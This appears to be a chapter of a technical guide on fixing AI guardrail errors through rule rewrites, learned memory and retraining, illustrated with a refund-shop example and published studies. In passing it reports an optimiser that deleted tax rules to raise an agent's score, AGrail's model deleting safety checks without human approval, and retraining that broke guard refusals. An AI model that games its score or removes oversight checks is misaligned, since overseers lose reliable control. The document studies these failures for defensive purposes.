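The label comes first because a wrong label can lead to a change that makes the agent worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes programs that automatically rewrote the instructions of contract-reviewing agents. A faulty import script marked clauses as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from their metadata, even if the human reviewer had described a violation. The agent correctly flagged one agreement for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but the faulty label made the flag count as a false alarm.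 In response, the optimising program deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

Wahi's later design has one model diagnose failures and another draft the edit. The diagnosing model is not allowed to suggest wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent an explanation to justify an edit it was already going to make.

Labels can also be wrong because the policy is unclear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of why people disagree about the safety of chatbot replies, distinguishes two problems. Some labellers misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the reply. Others disagreed about the policy itself, for example about whether a chatbot may answer a harmful remark with a follow-up question. Clearer instructions help with the first problem, but the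 second requires someone to decide what the policy should be.

### Why guardrails misread sound rules

A model-based guardrail can fail on a rule that any employee would apply correctly. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that gives guard models written policies of increasing complexity, finds that the models often match keywords related to a rule without checking who is speaking or whether the speaker affirms or denies the claim. When a policy contains exceptions, most models make more of their errors on those exceptions, either by missing one that applies or by waiving a rule when none does.

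In other cases the model fails to connect the words of a rule with the actions it is checking. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) examined 1,091 errors by a guard model for web agents, 90.3% of which were missed violations. In a sample of 100, one common mistake was confusing clicking on a text box with typing into it. The shop could have the same problem if its rules mention "refunds" and the agent's payment tool is called "issue credit". Naming the tool in the rule might fix it.

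A guardrail that seems to misread a rule may instead be missing a fact. *AgentPolicyForge* checked 12,000 labelled cases from another benchmark and found 207 whose labels disagreed with the visible evidence. For about 7,150 more, the visible evidence did not settle whether the agent had complied. If the shop's guardrail never receives the delivery date, rewording R4 will not make it count correctly, so the fix is to pass it the date.

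A bad rule is easier to tell from a misreading if the guardrail handles facts and rules separately. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes such a system from Fujitsu, which checks confidentiality agreements against a company's guidelines. A language model answers narrow true-or-false questions about the contract, and ordinary code combines the answers according to a logical rule. If the verdict is wrong but the answers are right, the fault is in the rule, whereas a wrong answer comes from a fault in the question or in the model's reading of the text.

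A model prompted with the original guidelines was 76.1% accurate on 475 decisions that the company's legal staff had checked. Adding a more explicit version of each rule raised accuracy to 84.4% without changing the model. The full system, with separate questions and code, reached 93.4%. Clearer wording therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain, though the test covered only one company's guidelines and five contracts.

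Rewriting a rule to make it explicit can also change the policy. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the original rule covered contracts that treat information as confidential without requiring anyone to mark it. The model's rewrite added contracts that explicitly waive marking, which the original did not mention. The addition is sensible, but it is a policy decision that a person should confirm.

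The system's automatic repair step is limited too, because it doesn't check whether a rule flags acceptable text. It tests each rule on a passage that breaks it and revises the rule if the system misses the violation, so a rule that flagged every contract would pass.

### How much evidence a change needs

Even a correctly diagnosed error may not justify a change. The shop's guardrail makes about twelve false blocks an hour, and loosening a rule to fix one of them also loosens it for every similar case.

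Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, describe a system that revises an agent's safety instructions after every task. A language model reads the completed run and the benchmark's verdict on it, and may then edit any of five kinds of text:

- the agent's general instructions
- a memory of short lessons
- step-by-step procedures
- lessons about what the agent has permission to do
- the guard policy, which tells the agent how to interpret the guard model's verdicts.

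This model must follow an order of preference that starts with "no change" and ends with editing the guard policy. It may not edit the guard policy based only on a single false alarm or missed violation. One verified failure can be enough for a memory note, but a new procedure requires the same failure in at least three tasks. Requiring more evidence for changes that affect more cases makes sense for the shop too.

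The experiments don't test that idea separately, because every version of the system uses it. Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, the text edits reduced unsafe outcomes from 28.4% to 18.0% and raised task success from 43.8% to 75.2%. Retraining the guard model halfway through brought unsafe outcomes down to 14.0%. Most of the improvement was on tasks with deliberate attacks. On 100 new tasks about ordinary safety, the version with text edits had unsafe outcomes in 23%, compared with 17% for a version that never changed. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that the lessons carried over. The system also received a reliable verdict after every task, which a shop seldom gets.

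For some errors, one case is enough to find the cause. The kettle complaint led an analyst to the shop's terms, which prove that R4 is wrong. More cases like it would show how often the mistake happens, but the shop doesn't need them to establish the error. But when a model misreads a message, the shop needs a group of similar errors to tell what the model is getting wrong, because the same model might handle a slightly different message correctly.

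### Persona Guardrail: editing lists of intents

Uber's Persona Guardrail checks requests to customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. Each agent has four lists: allowed requests, blocked requests, allowed replies and blocked replies. The lists contain short descriptions of intents, the kinds of thing a user might ask for or an agent might say. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the relevant lists along with each message and answers only "allow" or "block". When the guardrail makes mistakes, Uber usually edits the lists rather than changing the model.

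Pal and colleagues explain that another model drafts the first list of allowed intents from the agent's code, tools and instructions. Uber then runs the guardrail in shadow mode and adds any legitimate requests missing from the list. Known attack techniques go on a blocked list that all agents share. For the refund agent, an allowed intent might be "asks for money back on a delivered item", and a blocked one "asks about another customer's order".

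A one-word answer is fast, but it doesn't show an analyst which entry caused an error. To find out, the analyst can remove or reword a suspect entry in a copy of the lists and run the same message again.

Uber's system copies the four lists into a fixed snapshot for a policy. To make changes, staff clone the lists and edit the clone, so the active policy stays the same while they work and remains in force if they abandon the draft.

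A new product feature, a new kind of attack, a shift in traffic or an adjudicated error can start an investigation, but none of these signals can change the active policy. If frequent requests automatically became allowed intents, an attacker could get a forbidden request approved by sending it often enough. Uber also limits how many examples it takes from one source, so one person can't dominate the evidence.

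Developers or security analysts review the misclassified messages to decide whether users want something new, the product has changed, or someone has found a new attack. An offline proposer groups the errors and suggests edits in a new draft of the rules, but it cannot change labels, approve the draft or release it.

### Results on the PAGE benchmark

To test these lists, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages to and from four non-Uber agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The messages include ordinary requests, attacks, requests outside the agent's job, and mixtures of these. Some of the hardest are reasonable requests sent to the wrong agent, such as asking the travel agent to transfer money. The main comparison excludes the 180 mixed messages, leaving 1,004 that the guardrail should allow and 996 that it should block.

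| What the guardrail receives | Accuracy | False allows | False blocks | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Allowed list | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Allowed list after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocked list only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowed and blocked lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

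With only a general description, the model caught 92.6% of attacks. It was weaker on harmless requests that the agent was not supposed to handle, where the allowed list helped most. The team then studied the first list's errors and revised it, narrowing intents that were too broad and clarifying where each agent's job ended. False allows fell from 99 to 47, and false blocks from 37 to 36. These counts come from the same messages the team used to revise the list, but the gains were similar on held-out messages.

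The labels in PAGE come from the same allowed lists that the guardrail uses, so the benchmark measures how well the model applies the lists, not whether the lists are right. If the shop built a benchmark from R4 in the same way, the kettle block would count as correct.

Adding the blocked list raised false blocks from 36 to 82 and reduced false allows from 47 to 20. Pal and colleagues explain that overlapping lists give the model conflicting evidence. Suppose the shop allows "asks for a refund on a delivered item" and blocks "asks to send money to a new account". A customer who wants a refund sent to a new card because the old one expired matches both entries. But conflict between the lists may not fully explain the false blocks, because the blocked list caused 87 of them even when the model had no allowed list. Its entries may be broad enough to match legitimate messages.

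About half of the messages in PAGE should be blocked, so the trade-off looks better there than it would in the shop. At the shop's volumes, the same changes in the two error rates would stop about 54 more violations each week but also block about 9,100 more legitimate actions. Uber nevertheless keeps blocked lists in production, where a shared list lets it protect every agent from a new attack at once.

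The 180 mixed messages show how much an error rate can depend on a policy decision. Each combines a proper request with a forbidden one, such as a customer asking for a refund and a neighbour's address. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The overall false-block rate is 3.6% if the policy is to block such messages, but 17.1% if the policy is to allow them because part of the request is legitimate, even though the guardrail's decisions are the same. A team that saw the higher rate might start rewriting rules when it needed to settle the policy instead.

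Uber's production rates are below 1% for false blocks and below 2% for false allows. These rates should rest on known or adjudicated labels, but Pal and colleagues don't give the number of labelled cases or the period they cover. To show with 95% confidence that false allows are below 2%, a team would need to test about 150 known violations with no misses. The rate also depends on the mix of violations. When Uber was choosing a model, the one it later deployed approved 15% of a set of generic attacks on a production agent, so a rate below 2% probably reflects traffic in which most violations are easier to recognise than those attacks.

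### From traces to instructions for a coding agent

Uber's proposer edits lists, while the loop that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2026 can propose changes to anything around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. The harness includes the model's instructions, tools, required outputs and validation checks. The example agent answers questions about a fictional software company that a buyer is considering, using 24 files that sometimes contradict each other.

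The loop starts with five traces, one per question. For each trace, OpenAI supplies a comment of the kind a human expert might make, and a model adds its own observations. One comment is that two customers belong to the same parent company, so the business depends on that parent more than it appears to from its customer list. Another model then turns the traces and comments into five tests, each with an expected behaviour, a grading guide, and examples of a pass and a fail. The testing tool Promptfoo applies these tests to the agent's existing answers, using literal text checks and a judge model.

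All five answers passed. The tests came from those same answers, so this shows little about how good the agent is.

Next, a program called HALO reads the traces, comments, tests, results and current harness. It must sort each problem into one of three groups: a requirement missing from the harness, a requirement in the harness that the agent does not reliably follow, or a defect in the software or logging. The first two groups correspond to the shop's missing rules and misread rules. HALO has no group for mistaken feedback, and its instructions require it to treat human comments as first-class evidence.

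That gap matters even in this small example. One of the human comments asks the agent to mention the company's "rising burn", meaning that it spends more cash each month. The files give only one burn figure, $2.9 million a month, and don't show it rising. A test based on the comment still checks that the agent calls the burn "material/rising". A reviewer who compared the comment with the files could have caught the unsupported claim before it became a standard for later versions.

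The tests also missed a real error. In a summary from the first run, the agent explains why the board reports $43.0 million in annual recurring revenue and the finance department only $36.9 million. The two items it names add up to $3.9 million, but the gap is $6.1 million. One test forbids smoothing over this contradiction, but Promptfoo applied it only to the answer to a different question.

HALO's report ranks its recommendations by expected benefit, with the evidence for each and a way to check it. The top three are:

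1. Add a fixed record of key facts, with rules about which sources to trust.
2. Make the validation checks stricter.
3. Keep the five tests for future versions.

The second recommendation addresses a clear fault in the existing check, which accepts a claim as supported if the file it cites exists, even if the file doesn't support it. The first recommendation is riskier. Rules about which sources to trust could help with any company, but recorded facts about this company would help the agent pass these tests and be useless for the next acquisition.

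HALO had to propose three changes even though no test had failed. Cheng and colleagues' system can always report that no change is justified, and a system that proposes guardrail rules should have that option too. Without it, the shop would get new rules every week whether it needed them or not.

The report then goes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a file of instructions. Developers can review the traces, the tests, the code change and the release, or let the whole loop run automatically. OpenAI says a common starting point is to have a developer approve the code change. The demonstration ends before Codex edits anything, so it doesn't show whether the recommended changes would improve the agent.

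### Rewriting the refund rule

In the shop's random sample of 400 blocks, 204 were false. Suppose 60 of those came from R4. Each block in the sample represents 9.7 blocks in the week's traffic, so R4 causes about 580 false blocks a week.

A proposer given only these 60 cases could easily fix most of them by allowing refunds for up to 45 days after purchase. All 60 are legitimate refunds, so none of them is evidence against a looser rule. The proposer also needs cases that R4 blocked correctly. The table compares the 45-day draft with two others on four requests.

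| Request | Under the shop's terms | R4 now: 30 days after purchase | Draft A: 45 days after purchase | Draft B: 30 days after delivery | Draft C: customer asked within 30 days of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle: ordered 3 March, delivered 12 March, refund requested and proposed 8 April | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Toaster: ordered 3 March, delivered 5 March, refund requested and proposed 8 April | Block | Block | **Allow** | Block | Block |
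| Made-to-order table: ordered 3 February, delivered 20 March, refund requested and proposed 8 April | Allow | Block | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| Blanket: ordered 10 March, delivered 12 March, refund requested 10 April, proposed 14 April after the customer sent a photograph | Allow | Block | Allow | **Block** | Allow |

Draft A allows refunds for both the kettle and the toaster, because both customers asked for them 36 days after ordering. But the toaster had arrived a week before the kettle, and its refund period was over. The draft also still blocks the refund for the table, which took more than six weeks to arrive. If the draft fixed 52 of the 60 false blocks, it would allow about 500 more legitimate refunds a week. But if 30 of the 196 correct blocks in the sample were like the toaster's, it would also let through about 290 more violations a week, on top of the 100 that the guardrail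 already misses.

Draft B changes one word, "purchase" to "delivery", and fixes both problems. It still fails on the blanket, because the guardrail runs when the agent proposes the refund. The customer asked 29 days after delivery, but by the time the photograph arrived and the agent proposed the refund, 33 days had passed. Draft C therefore counts to the date of the request:

*Block a refund if the customer asked for it more than 30 days after the item arrived. This rule does not apply to items with no delivery date.*

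The second sentence leaves lost parcels to a separate rule. Without that sentence, the result for a missing date would depend on how a programmer wrote the comparison. The guardrail now also needs the date of the customer's first request, which the order lookup does not return. An employee makes these edits in a copy that may become version 13, while version 12 stays in force.

R4 is code, so the computer will apply the new wording exactly, but a model might not. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which describes a guardrail with an editable tree of rules, reports a test that split the category "credential access" into password files and API tokens, the keys that programs use to log in. After the split, the model classified 20 of 24 cases correctly. It got the other four wrong, and those were the only cases the edit affected. In one of them, the model called reading a password file harmless, although it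 had classified this as credential access before the split. The shop should therefore report separate results for the cases an edit is meant to change, alongside the overall score.

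## Updating the guardrail's memory or retraining its model

One edit fixed R4 because the shop could state the correct rule in a sentence. Other corrections are harder to state as a rule. The guardrail might block refunds for a leaking kettle, a cracked blender and a smoking lamp because the customers haven't sent them back. An employee could write an exception for each, but the next case will be slightly different. The shop can instead store the corrections in a memory that the guardrail consults, or use them to retrain the guardrail's model. In both cases, software decides which later cases each correction applies to.

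### AGrail's checklist

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that edits its own memory while it works. The memory is a set of safety checks, grouped by the kind of action they apply to. When the agent proposes an action, a language model retrieves the checks for similar actions and may reword them, merge duplicates or add new ones. A second copy of the model then deletes any check it considers redundant, mistaken or likely to block a legitimate action, and carries out the rest, sometimes with a tool that looks up a user's permissions. The guardrail saves the edited list for the next similar action.

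In the refund shop, the list for issuing a refund might include a check that the order belongs to the customer. If the second model judged this check to be a hindrance, it could delete the check without needing a complaint, a correct label or a person's approval.

On a benchmark of rules for web agents, continuous updating raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 67.9% to 84.1% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also depended on the order in which the cases arrived, averaging 72.8% and varying by 8.3 points across three random orders. A shop using such a model could end up with a noticeably different guardrail depending on the order in which its customers wrote.

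### How LiSA turns reports into rules

LiSA, which researchers at Google and Seoul National University published in May 2026, changes its memory only in response to reported mistakes. The underlying guardrail model stays fixed. In the refund shop, the method would work like this:

1. During the day, the guardrail makes its decisions, and software logs each reported mistake with the corrected decision.
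2. In the evening, a stronger language model reads that day's reports together and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "block". One might be "A leaking appliance qualifies for a refund without a return."
3. Software merges rules with similar meanings, adds up their evidence and keeps the most typical wording.
4. Software also groups similar cases from all the reports so far. If a group contains both cases to allow and cases to block, it writes narrow local rules about what separates them, for example whether the customer sent a photograph of the leak.
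5. The next day, the guardrail retrieves up to two broad and two local rules for each case, along with up to five similar past cases. It judges whether each rule applies and then decides. If it finds no usable rule, the original guardrail decides alone.

The local rules handle cases that look alike but need different decisions. If the shop should refund 70% of leaking appliances without a return, a broad rule that allows this for all of them will be wrong for the other 30%, however many reports the shop collects.

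### How much evidence a broad rule needs

Kim and colleagues treat each broad rule as having an unknown accuracy, the share of future cases in which its recommendation would be right. Before any reports arrive, they assume every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* reports that support the rule and *c* that contradict it, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution.

The rule's score is the lower 5% quantile of that distribution, so the rule's accuracy is above the score with 95% probability. The guardrail uses a broad rule only if its score is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, the formula is simple:

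score = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

| Supports | Contradictions | Score | Does the guardrail use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.224 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.607 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.529 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.571 | Yes |

The Beta score distinguishes a rule with one report, which supports it, from a rule with fifty reports that all support it. A simpler gate based on the share of supporting reports would treat them the same, because the share is 100% in both cases.

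Even so, 0.55 is a low threshold. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of any rule that passes is at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, which is 50%. A rule that has just passed with five supports has a lower expected error rate, one in seven. They recommend 0.55 only as a starting point and advise operators to adjust it to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Operators can also set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that block them. If the shop raised the threshold for allowing refunds to 0.80, a rule that allows them would need thirteen supports without a contradiction. The experiments used 0.55 for both kinds of rule, so they don't show how well separate thresholds would work.

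Local rules are not subject to this gate, because it would suppress the exceptions they are meant to capture. One case to allow and one similar case to block are enough to create a local rule. A single false report can therefore affect decisions the next day if it resembles a genuine report with the opposite label.

### LiSA's results in a simulated deployment

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two benchmarks about sharing private information and one about harmful requests to agents. The privacy simulations ran for ten days with 50 cases a day, and the harmful-request simulation ran for five days with 60 a day. At the end of each simulated day, every method received the correct decisions for the cases it had got wrong that day. The researchers then tested each method on separate cases, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

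Two of the comparison methods come from work on helping agents complete tasks. Synapse retrieves similar past cases. ReasoningBank turns an agent's experience into written lessons, normally from both successes and failures. Kim and colleagues gave it only failures, which made it roughly equivalent to LiSA's broad rules without the local rules or the gate. The table gives F1 (from 0 to 1) on the last day, averaged over the three benchmarks. For the last two columns, the researchers reversed a random share of the reported labels.

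| Method | Correct reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

ReasoningBank did well with correct reports but lost most of its advantage when a fifth of them were wrong. Synapse declined more slowly, probably because a mistaken stored case affects fewer decisions than a mistaken broad rule.

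With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's F1 from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959, although results then varied more between seeds. With 20% of labels reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the gate, below even Synapse, and 0.883 with a gate based on the plain share of supporting reports. When Kim and colleagues had the small guardrail model write the rules as well, F1 fell to 0.915 even with correct reports.

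These were simulations in English, built from benchmark cases, and every mistake came with a correction by the end of the day. Kim and colleagues point out that real reports may arrive late, share a bias or reflect changing norms.

### When reports are not independent

The Beta score is based on the assumption that each report is separate evidence about the rule, but LiSA's counting breaks this assumption. When the model writes a rule from a day's reports, the rule's starting counts come from all of that day's reports, including those about something else.

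Suppose the shop receives ten reports in a day, nine about false blocks and one about a false allow. Only one of the nine concerns a leaking appliance. The rule that leaking appliances qualify for a refund would still start with nine supports and one contradiction, for a score of 0.64, and the guardrail would use it the next morning. A rule to block the kind of refund that was wrongly allowed would start with one support and nine contradictions. A rule's initial score therefore mostly reflects which kind of mistake was more common that day.

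Merging can inflate the counts further. If the model writes two similar rules on the same day, LiSA adds their counts, so the same reports count twice. One of Kim and colleagues' example rules has 170 supports. Their longest simulations had 500 cases, and LiSA received corrections only for the ones it got wrong, so the 170 probably include many repeats. The gate improved results under noise, but that doesn't show that the scores measure what the formula is meant to measure.

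Better bookkeeping would not remove the problem, because the reports themselves can be related. If one customer with five accounts complains five times, the rule scores 0.607, although a single complaint is worth 0.224. Partial dependence matters as well, for instance when a forum post prompts many customers to make the same claim. A standard correction for correlated observations is:

effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

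Here *n* is the number of reports and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. If *r* is 0.25, five reports count as only 2.5 independent ones, which lowers the score from 0.607 to about 0.43. A hundred count as 3.9, for a score of 0.54. Such reports never count as more than four, which would score 0.549, so no number of them should open the gate. LiSA would open it at the fifth. The noise experiments reversed each label independently, so they did not test correlated reports.

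Unlike the simulated reports, the shop's complaints are also more often about false blocks than false allows, so a rule that allows too much will get supporting reports and few contradicting ones. Before relying on the score, the shop should count only reports that concern the rule, count each customer or incident once, and add false allows from its random samples.

### Retraining on executed tool calls

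A memory helps little if the model doesn't recognise the situation a rule describes. Retraining can address this, but it requires many labelled examples of proper and improper actions. *AgentPolicyForge*, which Amazon Web Services published in October 2026, generates such examples in simulated businesses with working databases and tools.

Software first fills in a policy template, such as "each transfer must not exceed a limit", for a particular tool and amount. A language model then writes a request meant to break or respect the policy. An agent that hasn't seen the policy reads the request and proposes a tool call. Software executes the call on a fresh copy of the database, records the result and discards calls that fail or don't match the request.

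Running the call makes the label more reliable, because the request alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. An agent asked for a $600 refund on a $500 order might propose $500, which is legitimate. But a successful call may still break the policy, since the database would also accept $600. A judge model therefore labels the call using the policy and the execution record, and a program checks the same rule in code. The researchers keep only cases that the program can decide. The guard's training input excludes the program's verdict and the result of the call, since neither would be available when the guard has to decide.

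Each of the ten training rounds uses around 150 examples, half of them violations. The examples include violations that the current guard missed and legitimate calls that it blocked. The training requests come from 698 scenarios. The tests use 254 others, of which 187 resemble the training scenarios and 67 come from groups that training never used. The table shows the share of runs in which a violation got through and the share of legitimate runs in which the guard blocked something.

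| Guard model | Test scenarios | False allows before and after training | False blocks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Similar | 19.6% → 8.2% | 3.6% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | New groups | 17.1% → 7.9% | 2.0% → 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Similar | 33.1% → 21.1% | 2.8% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | New groups | 39.5% → 20.4% | 2.6% → 9.9% |

Training the larger model more than halved its false allows but roughly doubled or tripled its false blocks. At the refund shop's volumes, the changes in the first row would each week stop about 230 more violations but also block about 7,800 more legitimate actions.

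Much of the improvement also came from blocking violations that the model had already flagged before training. The guard can let a call pass, ask for verification or block it, among other responses, and the table counts only blocks. In the similar scenarios, the larger model flagged 96.7% of violating calls for at least verification before training and 96.8% after. If every flag counts as a block, false allows fall only from 3.2% to 3.0% and false blocks from 14.6% to 12.5%. A shop that sends flagged refunds to an employee would therefore gain much less from this training than the table suggests.

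The labels are another weak point. The program found 1,095 violations in the released data, 180 of which the judge model had labelled compliant. People reviewed the test labels, but nobody measured the accuracy of the training labels. When the researchers trained the larger model on the program's labels instead, it let through more violations (11.4% in similar scenarios) but blocked fewer legitimate runs (6.5%).

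The test scenarios all use the same ten policy families as the training data. In a small trial elsewhere, with simulated tool responses, the trained guard let through 2.2% of violations but blocked 47.8% of legitimate calls. *AgentPolicyForge* recommends using executable checks directly where they are complete, so the shop should keep R4 in code and save retraining for rules that need judgement.

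### Training data when real failures are few

Building a working simulation takes a lot of effort for a team with only a handful of failures. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) trains a guard from a description of the rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. A language model lists the ways cases can differ and writes labelled borderline cases for each. A second model defends each label to two judge models, which have up to two rounds to agree with the label. If they don't, the first model revises the case using their objections or eventually discards it. The process continues until there are 1,000 training examples.

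Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks, including detecting whether a conversation breaks a rule about repeated questions and whether a reply contains health advice. On examples that people had written or collected, training raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 52–80% to 87–96% across the tasks. GPT-5-mini, the larger model that generated the training data, scored 73–94%. The trained GPT-4.1-nano matched or slightly beat GPT-5-mini on three tasks and clearly beat it on health advice.

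The debate over labels made the guard much more accurate. In one comparison, a guard trained on checked examples reached 85% accuracy, while one trained on unchecked examples reached 58%. A guard trained on examples that a single model had criticised and revised on its own reached 53%.

But the debate can only establish whether a label fits the description. If the shop described R4 with its old wording, the judges would agree on 1,000 examples that count from the date of purchase. The judges may also settle policy questions that the rule's owner should decide, such as what counts as repetition. In one generated conversation, a customer asked whether adding bets raises a payout, then whether adding them lowers it, and finally whether removing them lowers it. One judge considered these the same question rephrased, and the generator rewrote the conversation.

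Synthetic tests also overstate the accuracy of a guard trained on synthetic data. The trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 99% on synthetic health-advice cases but 89% on real ones. The shop should therefore test on its few real failures rather than train on all of them.

Sangfor's production loop works similarly, starting from at least 30 examples of a new threat. For a new kind of harmful content, the harmless training examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones, because a guard whose harmless examples were all unrelated could learn to block the whole topic. Requests for gambling tips, for instance, appear alongside requests for help to stop gambling. According to Ming and colleagues, the software then shifts the training set towards the kind of mistake the current guard makes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours of work under the manual process.

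### How retraining can damage other decisions

Editing a rule affects the cases its wording covers, but training changes weights that the model uses for every decision. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of attacks that WildGuard let through then rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Another of the models, IBM's Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none.

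Granite Guardian's result may exaggerate the danger. The test used 20 prompts and searched the answers for words of refusal, which is a poor way to measure a model whose job is to output a label. By the same measure, Meta's LlamaGuard refused only 5% of harmful prompts before training. Granite Guardian's answers after training neither refused nor complied, so the training may simply have broken the model. The training data also contained no examples of a guard's work, unlike the data at Sangfor or Amazon. Still, the experiment shows that training on harmless data can damage a guard, and that a retrained guard needs tests on threats unrelated to the update. Hossain and colleagues also tried a penalty that discourages changes to the internal features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. With it, WildGuard let through only 3.6% of attacks.

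Cheng and colleagues tested *SafeCoEvo*, the system that edits an agent's safety instructions after each task, with and without retraining its guard. With text edits alone, 7.7% of 300 held-out tasks had unsafe outcomes, and retraining the guard on the first 512 tasks left that figure unchanged. Further retraining on all 1,024 tasks lowered it to 5.7%, a difference of six tasks that could be chance. On two other benchmarks, the retrained guard caught slightly more unsafe cases but wrongly flagged slightly more safe ones. Most of the benefit in this system therefore came from the text edits, which are also the part a person can read.

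### Choosing between rules, memory and retraining

| | Written rule | Memory | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One clear case can be enough | Nominally five consistent reports for a broad rule in LiSA | 1,000 examples per task in BARRED, about 4,000 per threat at Sangfor |
| Speed | As fast as people can draft and test it | Overnight in LiSA | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor |
| Possible side effects | Cases that the wording covers | Cases that the search considers similar | Any decision |
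| Undoing one change | Restore the old wording | Delete the entry and the reports behind it | Retrain from an earlier version |
| What a reviewer can read | The whole rule | Each entry, but not which cases will retrieve it | Training examples and test results |

A written rule is the best choice when an employee can state it correctly. Memory suits local exceptions that are too numerous or too varied to write down, such as when a damaged appliance needs a photograph. Retraining is worth its risks when the model fails to recognise a whole class of cases, such as attacks written in classical Chinese, one of Sangfor's new threats.

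Deleting a rule from LiSA's memory may not remove it permanently, because LiSA keeps its earlier draft rules and reports and rebuilds its memory from them at every refresh. If an employee deletes the rule about leaking appliances in the afternoon, the evening refresh can bring it back. To prevent this, the employee also has to remove the drafts and reports that produced the rule, or add it to a list of rules that the refresh is not allowed to restore.

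The shop can undo a whole retraining by loading the previous weights, but removing the effect of one bad batch of data is harder. Sangfor and *AgentPolicyForge* both start each round from the previous round's model, so a mislabelled batch in round three influences every later version. To remove that influence, the shop would have to go back to the round-two model and repeat every round after it.

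### Where an approval gate would fit

A reviewer must approve the edited copy of a written rule before it becomes the active policy. The reviewer reads the new wording alongside the test results.

LiSA's published loop has no human approval step, and the refreshed memory takes effect in the next round. A review step would fit between the evening refresh and the next morning's traffic. The model writes at most three new broad rules a day, few enough for one person to read along with the reports they are based on. Local rules also need approval before their first use, since nothing else keeps them from taking effect. Each approval should apply to a rule's exact wording, because when LiSA merges similar rules, it keeps one of the existing texts, which may not be the one the reviewer approved.

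AGrail leaves no time for human review because it edits its checklist during each decision. The shop would have to freeze the checklist and approve changes in batches. In the tests on web agents, a frozen memory reduced accuracy compared with continuous updating, from 99.1% to 96.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 84.1% to 70.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

Retraining needs human approval both before and after the training run. Beforehand, the policy's owner should approve the description of the rule and read a sample of labelled examples, especially borderline ones. This review can catch mistakes that the tests would miss because they share them with the training data, such as wrongly counting 30 days from the date of purchase. Afterward, a reviewer should approve the frozen model based on its test results, because checking the data can't reveal damage done by the training itself.

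## Testing a proposed change on cases it has not seen

Draft C gives the right answer for the kettle, the toaster, the table and the blanket, but the employee wrote it with those four requests in view, so it was very likely to get them right. To estimate how well it will handle next week's refunds, the employee has to test it on cases that weren't used to write it.

### Separating discovery cases from held-out cases

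Uber divides its labelled cases before anyone starts on a change. Pal and colleagues describe a discovery pool, whose errors the proposer may study, and held-out pools, which are used to decide whether the candidate passes. Uber keeps connected conversations in the same pool, and does the same with near-duplicates and with variants from one attack campaign. Otherwise, if the kettle customer wrote on 8 April and again on 9 April, one message could go into the discovery pool and the other into a held-out pool, and the candidate would get credit for a case that the proposer had in effect already seen.

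Overlap between development and test cases is easy to miss. In PAGE, Uber's benchmark, only 83.1% of the 2,076 synthetic messages are unique. Some of the repetition is deliberate, because the team reused 288 proper requests to one agent as out-of-scope requests to another. The attack messages are a bigger risk because many come from templates and differ only in an address or an amount. A random split would put messages from the same template on both sides, and a search for exact duplicates would not find them.

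Related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose 300 held-out violations come from 100 conversations, three from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a conversation. They provide only as much information as 150 independent cases, by the correction used earlier for related complaints.

Uber uses three held-out pools, which the refund shop could fill like this:

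| Pool | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | A second refund for the same kettle: block | Behaviour that no release may break |
| Hard or hostile cases | A customer claims that a manager has already approved a refund after 60 days | Attacks and borderline requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic |
| Recent production cases | A random sample of last week's actions | The requests that customers make now |

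Uber sets a threshold for each of the three pools in advance, and a candidate must meet all of them. With a single combined score, a gain in one pool could hide a loss in another. For example, with 100 settled cases, 200 hard ones and 1,700 recent ones, a candidate that newly failed 20 settled cases and newly passed 25 recent ones would score higher overall, despite breaking a fifth of the behaviour the shop considers beyond dispute.

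The kettle case can join the settled cases used to test later versions. As a test of the version it prompted, it shows only that the employee fixed the intended error.

### Uber's split tests

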